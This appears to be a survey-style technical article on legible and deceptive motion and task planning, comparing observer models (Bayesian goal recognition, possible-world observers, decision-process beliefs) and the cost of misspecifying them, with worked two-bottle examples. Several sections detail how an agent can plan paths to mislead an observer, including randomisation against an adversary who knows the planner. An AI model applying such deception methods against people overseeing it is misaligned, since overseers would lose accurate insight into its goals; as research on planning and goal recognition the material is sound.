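# Observer models in legible and deceptive planning, and the cost of getting them wrong

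## What it means to plan for an observer's beliefs

Legible and deceptive planning are forms of automated planning in which an agent chooses its actions partly for what an observer will conclude from them. In the standard example, a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two bottles standing close together on a table, while a person watches and tries to tell which bottle it is going for. On the shortest path, the start of the reach would suit either bottle almost equally well, so she has to wait. If the arm first swings out to the right, away from the other bottle, she can tell sooner. If it drifts left and turns back late, she will probably guess wrong for a while.

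*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) develops the helpful version of planning for an observer's beliefs. It defines legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, and predictable motion as motion that matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. The paper compares the two to handwriting, which people make legible for others but leave predictable in a diary, where they write with minimal effort. When two bottles are far apart, reaching directly for one is both legible and predictable. When they are close together, a direct reach is still predictable, but an observer can't easily tell which bottle is the goal.

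Other work studies agents that plan to deceive the observer. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardiña, 2017) defines the task as finding a path that minimises the probability that an observer identifies the destination before the agent gets there. An agent can do this by "showing the false", which makes the observer confident in a decoy goal that she considers possible but the agent is not pursuing, or by "hiding the real", which keeps her unsure.

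Legible and deceptive planners are both belief-targeting planners, meaning that their objective depends on what an observer comes to believe about their goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) expresses the legible robot's aim as a nested sentence: the robot's goal is that the observer thinks that the robot's goal is G. The robot cannot access the observer's belief, so it has to compute it from an observer model, its own account of how the observer turns behaviour into beliefs about goals. It therefore always plans for the modelled observer, even when the actual observer is different.

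### Goal recognition

The observer's half of the problem is goal recognition, inferring an agent's goal from its observed actions. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, described the wider problem of recognising plans as planning in reverse. A planner starts from a goal and looks for a plan; a recogniser starts from part of a plan and looks for the goal. Their recogniser begins with a set of candidate goals and a prior probability P(G) for each. After some actions O it applies Bayes' rule:

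P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G) × P(G)

The hard part is the likelihood P(O | G), the probability of seeing these actions if G were the goal. Ramírez and Geffner fill it in with an assumption about effort: an agent heading for G is more likely to take a cheap plan than an expensive one. For each goal they compute a cost difference, which is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions minus the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The likelihood then falls off exponentially, in the form that physicists call a Boltzmann distribution:

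P(O | G) ∝ exp(−β × cost difference)

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the observer expects efficient behaviour. Masters and Sardina (2019) note in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that the observer's probabilities flatten out as β approaches zero.

The exponential lets the recogniser handle inefficient behaviour. An earlier method by Ramírez and Geffner accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained the observed actions. In one of their own examples, an agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, A to F, and reaches E by a route that is optimal for none of them. The earlier method rejects all six goals, but the graded method can still rank them. A, B and C lead up to the third step, C and D after the seventh, and E alone after the eleventh. After step six, the cost of reaching A through the observed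 moves is about 3.2 units higher than the cost of reaching it some other way. For C the difference is only about 0.8, so C ranks above A.

Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that the formula is an approximation, since it counts only the best plan that contains the observed actions and the best plan that doesn't. If four equally good plans lead to a goal and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives a probability of one half to seeing those actions, although not seeing them should be three times as likely. The baseline can be either the best plan that avoids the observations or the best plan overall, which Dragan and Srinivasa use. In open space these two plans hardly differ, because an agent can nearly always miss an observed point by a tiny distance. Masters and Sardina prove that in path-planning the two baselines give the same result under all but one set of conditions.

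### The two bottles in numbers

Put the hand ten units from each bottle and the bottles about 8.4 units apart, and let cost be path length. Each bottle has a prior of one half, and the observer has β = 1. The hand has moved four units straight towards the right-hand bottle, its true goal. Carrying on to that bottle brings the whole path to 10 units, the minimum, so the cost difference is 0. Going from there to the left-hand bottle would bring the path to 12, two more than a direct reach, so the cost difference for the decoy is 2. The two likelihoods stand in the ratio exp(0) to exp(−2), or 1 to 0.135, and the observer's probability for the true goal is

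1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88

A planner can change this number by directing the same first four units of movement elsewhere. In every row below, the hand then goes straight to the true goal.

| First four units of the reach | Path length if the true goal is the target | Path length if the decoy is the target | Observer's probability for the true goal | Extra length paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the true goal | 10 | 12 | 0.88 | 0 |
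| Swung outwards, away from the decoy | 10.5 | 13.6 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| Up the middle | 10.6 | 10.6 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| Straight at the decoy | 12 | 10 | 0.12 | 2 |

A legible planner would swing the arm outward, which adds half a unit to the route to the true goal and 1.6 units to the route to the decoy, the left-hand bottle. An observer comparing the two detours would see that the swing is much more wasteful if the arm is heading for the decoy. A hiding planner would move the arm up the middle. A misleading planner would move it toward the decoy, which adds four times as much to the route to the true goal as the outward swing does.

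These shapes appear throughout the literature, but their names can mislead. Dragan and Srinivasa use *exaggeration* for the outward swing that makes the goal clearer. In deceptive planning, the word means nearly the opposite. An exaggerated path in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) seems to target a false goal but ends at the true one. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) describes three deceptive paths for a simulated robot with two targets. The exaggerating path goes close to the false target first, the switching path weaves from side to side while advancing, and the ambiguous path stays equally far from both targets until late.

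The figure of 0.88 depends on a normalization convention. The formula Masters and Sardina adopt from Ramírez and Geffner also makes the probabilities of seeing and not seeing the actions add up to one for each goal, so the likelihood is exp(−βd) / (1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the cost difference. For differences of 0 and 2, this gives likelihoods of 0.50 and 0.12, and a probability of 0.81 for the true goal. Both conventions rank the goals in the same order, but a planner with a threshold of, say, 0.85 would accept the direct reach at 0.88 but not at 0.81.

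In the simple exponential form, the distance already travelled cancels when the observer compares the bottles, because it is the same whichever one the arm is after. If the arm circled the table twice before reaching the same point, this observer's belief would still be exactly 0.88. Masters and Sardina make use of this in an airport example, where a surveillance system can rank the gates a passenger might be heading for using only the entrance and the passenger's current position, ignoring trips to buy a paper or a coffee. The cancellation is a problem for a planner that targets beliefs, because a real person would surely wonder about the circling.

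### What the planner maximises

The table scores belief at a single moment, four units in. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, defines the legible objective almost as simply, as choosing the actions after which the observer's updated belief in the true goal is highest. Most planners score the whole path instead. Dragan and Srinivasa average the observer's probability for the true goal over every moment, with a weight that shrinks as the motion goes on, such as the time remaining, so early clarity counts for more. The arm's exaggerated outward swing came from maximising this score, without anyone programming it explicitly.

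Left to itself, the maximisation does not stop. Dragan and Srinivasa show that with two goals and their cost function, which adds up squared velocities, a further swing outwards always raises the score a little, so the path can become arbitrarily strange. They put a ceiling on its cost. (They write this ceiling as β too, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.)

Deceptive objectives reward the opposite beliefs from legible ones. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) uses a general form of Markov decision process (the usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions) in which the reward for each step depends on what the observer believes at that step. Masters and Sardiña rank paths by how much of the journey the agent has completed when it reaches the last deceptive point on the path.

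### What an observer model has to fix

The two-bottle example assumed answers to many questions, and a planner that will face a real observer needs an answer to each of them.

- Which goals does she consider? The example allows two and nothing else, so the probabilities must add up to one over the bottles however oddly the arm behaves. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe a formulation with an extra hypothesis for behaviour that none of the observer's explanations fits, and legible planning is the special case that gives this hypothesis a prior of zero. Dragan and Srinivasa's viewers did not follow that rule: when the path strayed far enough, they inclined to the view that the robot was going for neither object.
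- What prior does she start with? Equal priors are a convenience. Someone who doubts that the gripper can hold the left-hand bottle has made up much of her mind before the arm moves.
- What does she think actions cost? The costs in the formula are the ones she has in mind, which may not be the robot's. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected a particular two-armed robot to reach for an object, they got five different paths with five different reasons.
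- How much waste does she expect, in other words what is β? Some papers parametrise this the other way up. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) a parameter α stands for the inefficiency the observer expects, so a large α corresponds to a small β.
- What can she see? Sreedharan and colleagues give the observer a sensor model, a rule that says which actions look alike to her. Absence is evidence as well. In a grid example from *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), an agent heading for one particular goal would have shown up in a certain visible cell at the second step, and when it fails to appear there the observer's belief in that goal drops.
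- When does she update? An online observer revises her beliefs after every step. An offline observer judges the whole record afterwards, and for her a feint in the first few steps may be worth nothing, because she can see where the path went next.
- How does evidence count over time? Dragan and Srinivasa's shrinking weight belongs to the planner's objective, and changing it moves the exaggeration earlier or later in the reach. But it only makes sense alongside some assumption about when the observer commits herself, and whether she holds on to a first impression.
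- Does she suspect that the behaviour is staged? A literal observer assumes that the agent simply pursues its goal, without regard to being watched. A recursive observer reasons that the agent is choosing its actions for their effect on her beliefs.

The last question is a problem even for a planner that answers all the others correctly, because the Boltzmann likelihood describes an agent that is not acting for an audience, and a belief-targeting planner is. Dragan raises the same difficulty with the roles reversed. A robot that learns from a person usually assumes that the person acts near-optimally, but people who know the robot is learning simplify and exaggerate their actions, as a gymnastics coach does for a pupil, which makes the assumption wrong. Most planners still assume a literal observer. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that its observer model is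 simplified and static, and that an adversary who sees the same deceptive motion repeatedly may learn to recognise it.

### Misspecification cost

When the observer model is wrong, the planner may choose the wrong plan. Write V(plan, observer) for the value of a plan in front of a given observer: what her beliefs are worth to the planner, less the price of the path. The planner assumes an observer M and meets a real observer R. The misspecification cost is then

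V(best plan for R, R) − V(best plan for M, R)

The cost of a wrong observer model is the value lost by planning for the assumed observer, M, instead of the real one, R. Both plans are evaluated using R's beliefs. The value the planner expected to achieve against M is not part of the calculation, and a plan can score very well against M while doing very badly against R. The cost is never negative, and it is zero whenever the wrong model still picks the right plan. This is common enough that a wrong observer model is not by itself a reason for alarm.

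The extra path length of a belief-targeting plan over the shortest route is separate from the misspecification cost, which comes from an incorrect observer model. Even a planner with a perfect observer model has to travel this extra distance. A planner can calculate the distance before moving, but it cannot determine the misspecification cost from its own calculation.

Suppose that each unit of extra path subtracts 0.1 from a reach's value, measured on the scale of the observer's probability, and that only the four reaches in the table are available. For the assumed observer, who has equal priors, the outward swing has a value of 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91 to a legible planner. The direct reach has a value of 0.88, so the planner swings. If the real observer initially gives the true goal a probability of 0.55, the swing is still the best choice and the misspecification cost is zero. If she starts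 at 0.95, because she has just asked for that bottle, the direct reach would have made the goal clear enough, bringing her to 0.993 with no extra path. The swing brings her to 0.998, but its extra path reduces its value to 0.948, so the misspecification cost is 0.045.

A misleading planner can lose far more. Its score is the probability that the observer assigns to the decoy, again minus 0.1 per extra unit of path length. Against the assumed literal observer, heading for the decoy scores 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68, the best of the four plans. If the real observer instead treats every opening move as a feint and infers the opposite goal, she gives the decoy a probability of 0.12, and the same plan scores 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08. The best plan against her would have been the legible planner's outward swing, which she would misread as a move toward the decoy, for a score of 0.91. The misspecification cost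 is therefore 0.91 − (−0.08) = 0.99, nearly the full range of the probability. The chosen path adds the same two units of length whoever is watching.

In a simulation, the experimenter specifies both M and R, so they can compute this loss exactly. R is unknown for human observers, but the experimenter can show them several plans and record which goal they guess and how soon. The gap between the planner's choice and the best plan tested is an estimate of the loss. This estimate tends to be too low, because the best plan for those observers may not have been tested.

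## The observer models built into existing planners

A published planner defines its assumed observer in a few lines of mathematics, and that definition largely determines which algorithm can find the plan. If the observer's beliefs change smoothly as a hand moves, the planner can improve a path through small adjustments. If the observer instead keeps a list of possible worlds, the planner has to search over such lists.

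### Observers who compare detours

Dragan and Srinivasa get their likelihood by counting paths. Of all the ways the hand could travel from its start S to a goal G, they ask what share begin with the movement so far. Each path counts in proportion to exp(−C), where C is its cost, so a wasteful path counts for little but never for nothing. Summing over every possible path is impractical, so they let the cheapest path stand in for each sum (Laplace's method). This leaves

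P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

Q is the hand's current position, C(S→Q) is the cost so far, V_G(Q) is the least cost of finishing from there, and V_G(S) is the least cost of the whole reach. The exponents combine to give the negative of the familiar cost difference, with the rationality parameter fixed at 1. When the cost is quadratic, such as summed squared velocity, the terms the approximation drops are the same for every goal and cancel.

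Written out, their legibility score, the weighted average of the observer's probability for the true goal G*, is

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, T − t. In the two-bottle example, with path length as the cost, the observer's beliefs after 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 units of movement get weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The direct reach gives beliefs of 0.50, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.99, for a score of 0.71. The outward swing gives 0.50, 0.86, 0.97 and 1.00, for a score of 0.75. About four fifths of the gain comes from the higher belief at 2.5 units.

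Because this belief is a smooth function of the hand's position, the planner can calculate which way to move each point on the path to make the path more legible. Dragan and Srinivasa start from the most predictable path and improve it step by step, so the result may be only a local optimum. If there is an obstacle on the table, the planner may move the arm closer to it than anyone would expect, because that side separates the goals better. With three objects in a row, the most legible reach for the middle one is the direct reach, since any exaggeration would suggest one of its neighbours.

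Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser handles any problem in which actions have definite effects and both agent and observer know the starting situation, and it does not require smoothness. At every update, it runs an ordinary planner twice for each candidate goal to compute a cost difference, so ten goals take twenty runs.

Masters and Sardiña built their deceptive paths on this recogniser. As Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023) recount in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, they call a step truthful when the true goal is more probable than every other goal. The last deceptive point is the last place on the path where the true goal has not yet pulled ahead. Its position follows from the cost differences. Write d for the shortest distance between two places, S for the start and D for the decoy. With equal priors, the true goal leads at a position n when

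d(n, G*) − d(S, G*) < d(n, D) − d(S, D)

Suppose the agent has visited the decoy and is heading straight for the true goal, with a distance x still to go. It is then d(D, G*) − x from the decoy, and the two sides balance at

x = ½ [d(D, G*) + d(S, G*) − d(S, D)]

Within that distance of the true goal, no route can make the decoy look as likely as the true goal, because the agent is too far from the decoy. Masters and Sardiña call this distance the radius of maximum probability. If there are several decoys, only the smallest radius matters.

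For the bottles, x is half of 8.4, or 4.2 units, so the last deceptive point is midway between them. A simple strategy from the same work is to visit the decoy first. The hand moves to the left-hand bottle and then across, covering 18.4 units. Moving straight up to the midpoint and then turning takes only 13.3. Both routes stay deceptive until 4.2 units remain, but the shorter one only keeps the observer undecided, while the longer one makes her believe in the decoy. The rationality parameter β does not appear in the formula. It changes how confident the observer is, but with equal priors it cannot change which goal she considers more likely.

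Price and colleagues object to counting indecision as deception, since an observer who thinks the true goal is one of several candidates is correct. They also want a measure that doesn't depend on any particular recogniser. They define an action as truthful if some optimal plan from the current state to the real goal begins with it, and deceptive otherwise. This definition uses no probabilities, but it still relies on the idea that efficient behaviour reveals a goal, and it ignores earlier actions. Once the hand has reached the left-hand bottle, the whole move across to the right-hand one is optimal and therefore truthful, but the cost-difference observer would still favour the decoy for the first 4.2 units of that move.

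### An observer who rules goals out

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, do without efficiency altogether. Their observer knows what the agent can do but sees it through coarse sensors, and she keeps every state of the world that fits what the sensors have reported. After a new observation o, her set of possible states changes from b to

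b′ = { s′ : some state s in b and some action a lead to s′ and produce o }

The observer keeps a set of possible states and treats none as more probable than another. A goal remains possible if it holds in at least one of these states. A plan is k-ambiguous if it reaches the true goal and at least k of the candidate goals are still possible at the end. It is j-legible if at most j are still possible.

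In the port example, the observer's informants know the initial stock. They can report that a crate went onto a ship or that new cargo arrived, but not which crate or what cargo. The observer can work out which crate is on the ship if the port loads a sensitive red crate before taking delivery of new stock, but not if the delivery comes first. The two plans cost the same and leave the dock in the same condition, so an observer who compares costs couldn't tell them apart.

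This observer is offline, which affects which plans count as legible. In an earlier version under the same title, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) describe a robot that can assemble chairs or tables. It can make clear that it is building a chair by starting with the seat or the back instead of the legs, which a table also needs. But the formal definition tests only the last set of states, and a complete record that includes a seat indicates a chair no matter when the seat was added, so starting with the seat helps only an online observer. In the port example, the order matters even offline, because it changes what the observer can prove from the finished record.

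Offline deception also depends on the observer having poor sensors. An observer who sees everything is left with one possible final state, the true one, in which the agent is at its goal. Planners that assume full visibility therefore score the observer's beliefs during the plan, while Kulkarni and colleagues can score them at the end.

Their observer may also know how the planner works. An adversary with a copy of the planner could run it for each candidate goal and see which run reproduces the observations. To prevent this, the planner draws a random set of k goals that includes the true one, picks one at random, and plans as if that were the true goal. It keeps the resulting observations, discards the plan, and looks for another plan that produces the same observations but reaches the real goal. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that even an adversary with unlimited computing power can then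 identify the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k. The bound assumes that she has no earlier reason to favour one of the k goals. If she does, the observations will not change her mind, whether she is right or wrong, so her chance of identifying the true goal may exceed 1/k.

The search takes a lot of time and memory because it runs over sets of states. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 states, and about 10^308 possible sets of them. Kulkarni and colleagues prove the problem EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory it needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In tests on Blocksworld, a standard block-stacking problem, with five candidate goals and k set to 3, planning took 197 seconds on average, compared with about one second for an optimal plan with no observer. The plans were not much longer, at 12.3 steps versus 9.6. These averages leave out the 8 problems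 in 50 that ran past a twenty-minute limit.

### One planner, three stereotypes

An online planner for a cooperative observer must choose each action by how the observer will interpret it, and there is more than one reasonable way to model that interpretation. In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) use the term "observer stereotype" for a prior combined with a rule for the likelihood, and they use three likelihoods.

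- The strict rule is Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method, from 2009, with a likelihood of 1 for the goals it accepts and 0 for the rest.
- The graded rule of 2010 is 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ is the cost difference. (The formula as printed has the sign reversed, which would make waste count in a goal's favour.)
- A rule from 2017 uses landmarks, the actions that every valid plan for a goal must include. A goal's likelihood is proportional to the number of its landmarks among the observed actions, divided by the number of candidate goals whose landmarks overlap with its own.

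In their illustration, a robot has letter blocks and wants to spell BASH, but the observer thinks it might be spelling HABS. The most efficient first move, picking up H and putting it on the table, suits both words. The planner instead picks up S, which at that point is efficient only for BASH, and then builds ASH on top of the B. If no other informative move is left, it may take the A off and put it back. The planner's task is to change the observer's belief, and the robot does not have to finish the word in the process.

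At every step the planner measures how far the observer's belief is from certainty about the true goal, and it searches for action sequences that keep the average distance small. It looks ahead, takes the first action of the best sequence it finds, and plans again. It stops once the observer's probability for the true goal exceeds the probability for every other goal by at least 1 divided by the number of goals. With two goals, the true goal must reach a probability of 0.75.

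MacNally and colleagues gave the planner the 2010 rule with β = 1 and then tested it on all three simulated observers, a rare case of testing a planner on observers it was not built for. They counted the actions it needed to reach the required lead and compared the result with LAMA, an ordinary planner that ignores the observer. Depending on the test domain, the transparent planner needed 44% to 85% as many actions as LAMA with the 2010 observer, 37% to 83% with the 2009 observer, and 96% to 192% with the landmark observer.

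The worst result came from an intrusion-detection domain, where planning for the wrong observer took nearly twice as long as ignoring the observer. MacNally and colleagues trace this to the looping behaviour in the BASH example. Taking a block off and putting it back can persuade an observer who compares costs, but it delays the landmarks that the other observer looks for. The two cost-based rules are similar, so the success with the 2009 observer is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

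### Beliefs inside a decision process

In the planners so far, an action always has its intended effect. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, where an action may lead to several outcomes with known probabilities. Their observer model has a prior, a cost function, and an efficiency parameter α, which works like 1/β. For each goal, the observer expects the agent to minimise its expected cost minus α times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are.

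Her belief then has a simple approximate form:

P(G | path) ∝ exp([V_G(current state) − V_G(start)] / α) × P(G)

V_G(s) is roughly minus the cost of getting from s to G, so the bracket measures the agent's progress towards G. The published equation omits the division by α, but the formula for the expected behaviour requires it. After four units of the direct reach, the hand has made four units of progress towards the true bottle and two towards the decoy. The observer's probability for the true goal is then 0.88 with α = 1, as before, 0.98 with α = 0.5, and 0.52 with α = 20.

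The planner converts these beliefs into a charge for every step. For exaggeration, which here means feigning a decoy, the charge is

1 + P(true goal) − P(most probable decoy)

With α = 1, four units into the reach, the cost of a step is 1.76 on the direct path, 1.00 up the middle and 0.24 on the path straight toward the decoy. For ambiguity, the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of every ordered pair of goals. This sum is 0 up the middle and 1.52 on each of the other two paths.

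Since the belief depends only on the start and the current state, the planner can calculate it for every state before the agent moves, with one round of computation per goal. Each state then has a fixed charge, and finding the best policy becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves to a global optimum. Dragan and Srinivasa's climb can stop at a local one. (Savas and colleagues compare their paths with a gradient method in user studies, which come later.)

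The agent incurs no penalty in states where the observer is certain of the decoy, so it could stay in them forever. A second linear program therefore selects the quickest of the equally deceptive policies. The method can also include time limits. In a test on a road map of Manhattan with real traffic speeds, the agent had to reach its goal on time with a probability of 0.8. It headed towards the decoy first when it had 40 minutes, but drove straight to its goal when it had 30.

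Raising α first moves the agent's path towards the decoy, then away from it. In a grid where each step costs 10, an agent facing an observer with α of 1 or less only has to leave the region that an efficient traveller would use. As α rises, the observer becomes harder to mislead, so the agent goes closer to the decoy. From α = 20, the agent takes a shortest path because nothing it does will change the observer's beliefs much. Savas and colleagues assume that the agent knows both α and the observer's cost function, and they leave for future work how sensitive the plans are to that knowledge.

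Miura and Zilberstein's observer-aware Markov decision process is more general, because it does not fix a particular observer model. To the usual states, actions and outcome probabilities it adds a set of possible goals (or, more broadly, types of agent) and a function B that turns any history of states and actions into a belief b about them. The reward R(s, a, b) can depend on the state, action and belief. A legible planner could set R to b(true goal) minus the cost of the action, and a deceptive planner could reward b(decoy) instead. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, which reviews Miura and Zilberstein's 2020 work on legible decision processes, reports their observation that a planner can keep increasing legibility by accepting a higher cost, so it nearly always has to balance the two.

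The function B can take account of things that the formula of Savas and colleagues cannot. Suppose the hand hovers over the left-hand bottle and then returns to the centre line. An observer who looks only at the start and the present position is back at 0.50, but B can let the hovering count. The price is the number of histories. With four possible moves at each step, there are more than a million after ten steps. The planner can avoid listing them if the observer is a Bayesian who updates one action at a time,

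b′(G) ∝ b(G) × P(a | s, G)

because the current state and belief then hold everything it needs. It still has to plan over beliefs, of which there may be a great many.

### The observer's own map

Dragan and Srinivasa's arm shares a table with its observer, and the agent in Miura and Zilberstein's process shares its task model with its observer. Persiani and Hellström drop the assumption that the two share a model in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*. The paper appeared online in 2026, but Persiani's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions*, lists it as accepted for a 2021 workshop, and the paper's most recent references date from 2020. It is therefore better read as a contemporary of the work by Savas and colleagues than as a reply to it.

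One example is a scout robot searching a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a screen. The robot's sensors pick up obstacles that the commander's map does not show. To make its destination clear to her, the robot has to look efficient on her map. It therefore takes a route that keeps away from the other rooms, even though this route crosses obstacles she cannot see and is less efficient than the robot's own best path.

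In general, a function T translates the planner's version of the problem into the observer's, including the actions, the starting situation and the goals. The planner works out the cost of a plan in its own model and the legibility in hers. Its likelihood uses a ratio of costs rather than a difference:

P(plan so far | G) ∝ exp(R / τ), where R = cost of the best plan for G / cost of the best plan for G that contains the observed actions

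R is 1 for efficient behaviour and falls towards 0 as waste grows, and τ corresponds to 1/β. Unlike the cost difference, the ratio depends on the distance already travelled. Four units into the direct reach, R is 10/10 for the true bottle and 10/12 for the decoy, and with τ = 0.1 the observer assigns the true goal a probability of 0.84. If the arm had first wasted 20 units circling the table, the ratios would be 10/30 and 10/32, and the probability would drop to 0.55.

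The algorithm uses an existing planner, designed to produce varied solutions, to generate up to 200 plans for the true goal. It translates each plan through T, averages the plan's legibility over its successive steps, subtracts a penalty for length, and keeps the plan with the highest score. The average can put all its weight on a single step, so the same formula covers an observer who judges only the finished plan if that step is the last one.

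Without the length penalty, plans can become much longer. In a block-stacking domain, where the robot can repeat informative moves, the chosen plans were 2.4 times as legible as the optimal ones and 6.2 times as long. In the intrusion domain, they were no more legible than the optimal ones. A strong penalty brought the length back to normal but removed nearly all the extra legibility. These tests also simulated observers who miss up to 80% of the actions and their details. But the planner always had the same T as the simulated observer, so the tests do not show how well it would perform if it had the observer's map wrong.

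### The models side by side

| Planner | Goals | Prior | Likelihood | Observation | Timing | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa | Fixed list | Any; often equal | exp(−cost difference) | Whole motion | Online, early moments weigh more | None |
| Ramírez and Geffner; Masters and Sardiña | Fixed list | Any | Falls as cost difference grows | Actions or positions, possibly with gaps | Online; up to the last deceptive point for deceptive paths | None |
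| Kulkarni and colleagues | Fixed list | None | Possible or impossible | Coarse sensor reports | Offline | Observer may rerun the planner |
| MacNally and colleagues | Fixed list | Any; equal in tests | Graded rule inside the planner; three rules in tests | Every action | Online, until the true goal has a clear lead | None |
| Savas and colleagues | Fixed list | Any | exp(progress / α) | Start and current state | Online, with an adjustable discount | None |
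| Miura and Zilberstein | Fixed set of goals or types | Part of the belief function | Open | Full history | Online | Possible if the belief function includes it |
| *Probabilistic Plan Legibility* | Fixed list | Any | exp(cost ratio / τ) | Actions, possibly incomplete | Online average over steps | None |

All seven families give the observer a fixed list of goals that includes the true one. The planner can then turn likelihoods into probabilities by dividing each by their sum, or count the goals that remain. Without such a list, it would need a likelihood for "something else", which it couldn't compute because a planner can't run on an unspecified goal.

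Most of them also assume that the observer knows the agent's options and their costs. The same planning software can then compute both what the agent should do and what the observer would expect it to do. Persiani and Hellström drop the assumption of a shared model but still need a known translation. Similarly, the efficiency assumption lets the probabilistic models use calculated costs instead of data on how people interpret behaviour, even for problems that no one has watched an agent solve. Kulkarni and colleagues do not assume efficiency, but their method has to search over sets of states.

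Assuming a literal observer saves the most computation. Her beliefs about a path depend on the path, not on the policy that produced it, so the planner can compute her beliefs first and then choose a plan. If she instead suspects that the planner is acting for show, the meaning of a detour depends on how often this planner makes detours for show, which in turn depends on what it predicts she will conclude. The planner would then have to solve for its own behaviour and her beliefs together. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this circularity by randomising, so that even an adversary who knows the whole procedure cannot work backwards from what it observes to a single goal.

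## What a wrong observer model costs in theory

Some errors in an observer model hardly affect which plan is best. Others make a signal point to the wrong goal.

### A general bound

Suppose that a plan's value in front of the assumed observer M and its value in front of the real observer R differ by at most ε, for every available plan. Let m be the best plan for M and r the best plan for R. The misspecification cost splits into three parts:

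V(r, R) − V(m, R) = [V(r, R) − V(r, M)] + [V(r, M) − V(m, M)] + [V(m, M) − V(m, R)]

The first and last brackets are each at most ε, and the middle one cannot be positive because m is the best plan for M, so the cost is at most 2ε. The same step appears in proofs about other agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes that a learned utility function is within ε of the true one for every possible history, and its proof adds 2ε when it uses the learned function to compare two policies.

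The loss can reach this limit. Suppose two plans are worth 0.6 and 0.4 in front of R, but 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 in front of M. The planner picks the second and loses 0.2, while ε is just over 0.1. But if m beats every other plan by more than 2ε in front of M, it is also the best plan in front of R, and the planner loses nothing.

The bound is often too loose to be useful, because ε comes from the plan for which the model's error is largest, even if no sensible planner would choose that plan. For example, the legible planner assumed equal priors when the real observer already gave the true bottle a probability of 0.95. The assumed and real observers differ most after a reach straight at the decoy, when the assumed observer gives the true bottle 0.12 and the real one gives it 0.72. That makes ε 0.60 and the bound 1.20, which is more than any two probabilities can differ by, while the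 actual loss was 0.045.

A planner also rarely knows ε. Testing an observer model on recorded behaviour gives an average error, which can be tiny even when ε is large. Suppose a planner has 1,000 plans, the best of which is worth 0.6. Its model is exactly right about 999 of them but assigns a value of 1 to the remaining plan, which is worth nothing. The average error is only 0.001, yet the planner picks the worthless plan and loses 0.6. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this problem in systems that learn a reward function from people's comparisons and then optimise it. The learned function has to be reliable in the regions that optimisation leads to, and a good fit to existing data does not guarantee that. Belief-targeting planners are especially vulnerable because they look for exaggerated and roundabout paths, which are rare in records of ordinary behaviour.

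Changing one part of the observer at a time gives a more useful picture.

### A wrong rationality parameter

With two goals, the observer's belief depends on a single gap, the cost difference for the decoy minus the cost difference for the true goal. With equal priors,

P(true goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

For any positive β, a larger gap gives a higher probability. So if the planner wants the strongest signal at a single moment and path length carries no penalty, it picks the same plan whatever positive β it assumes. Among the four reaches for the bottle, it always picks the outward swing, which has the largest gap, 3.1.

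A wrong β matters more when the robot acts on a probability threshold. A gap of 1.39 gives a probability of 0.80 at β = 1 but only 0.67 at β = 0.5. Reaching 0.80 at β = 0.5 takes a gap of 2.77. On the direct reach, an observer with β = 1 gets to 0.80 after about three units of movement, and one with β = 0.5 after about five. If a robot assumes β = 1 when the observer has β = 0.5, and waits for 0.80 before doing something else, such as turning to a second task, it would stop signalling about two units too early.

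Penalizing path length can also make the choice of plan depend on β. At a penalty of 0.1 per extra unit, the outward swing, which adds half a unit, beats the direct reach only if β is between about 0.2 and 1.3. Below that range the observer learns little from either reach, and above it the direct reach is already clear enough. But a legible planner that swings when it shouldn't can lose at most 0.05, the penalty for the swing. A misleading planner can lose more. If the real β is 0.1, heading for the decoy scores 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35, while the direct reach scores 0.45 with no penalty.

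With three goals, a wrong β can reverse the choice between two plans even when path length is not penalized. Suppose plan A has a gap of 3 to one decoy and 0.5 to the other, and plan B has a gap of 1.2 to both.

| Observer's β | Probability of the true goal under plan A | Under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

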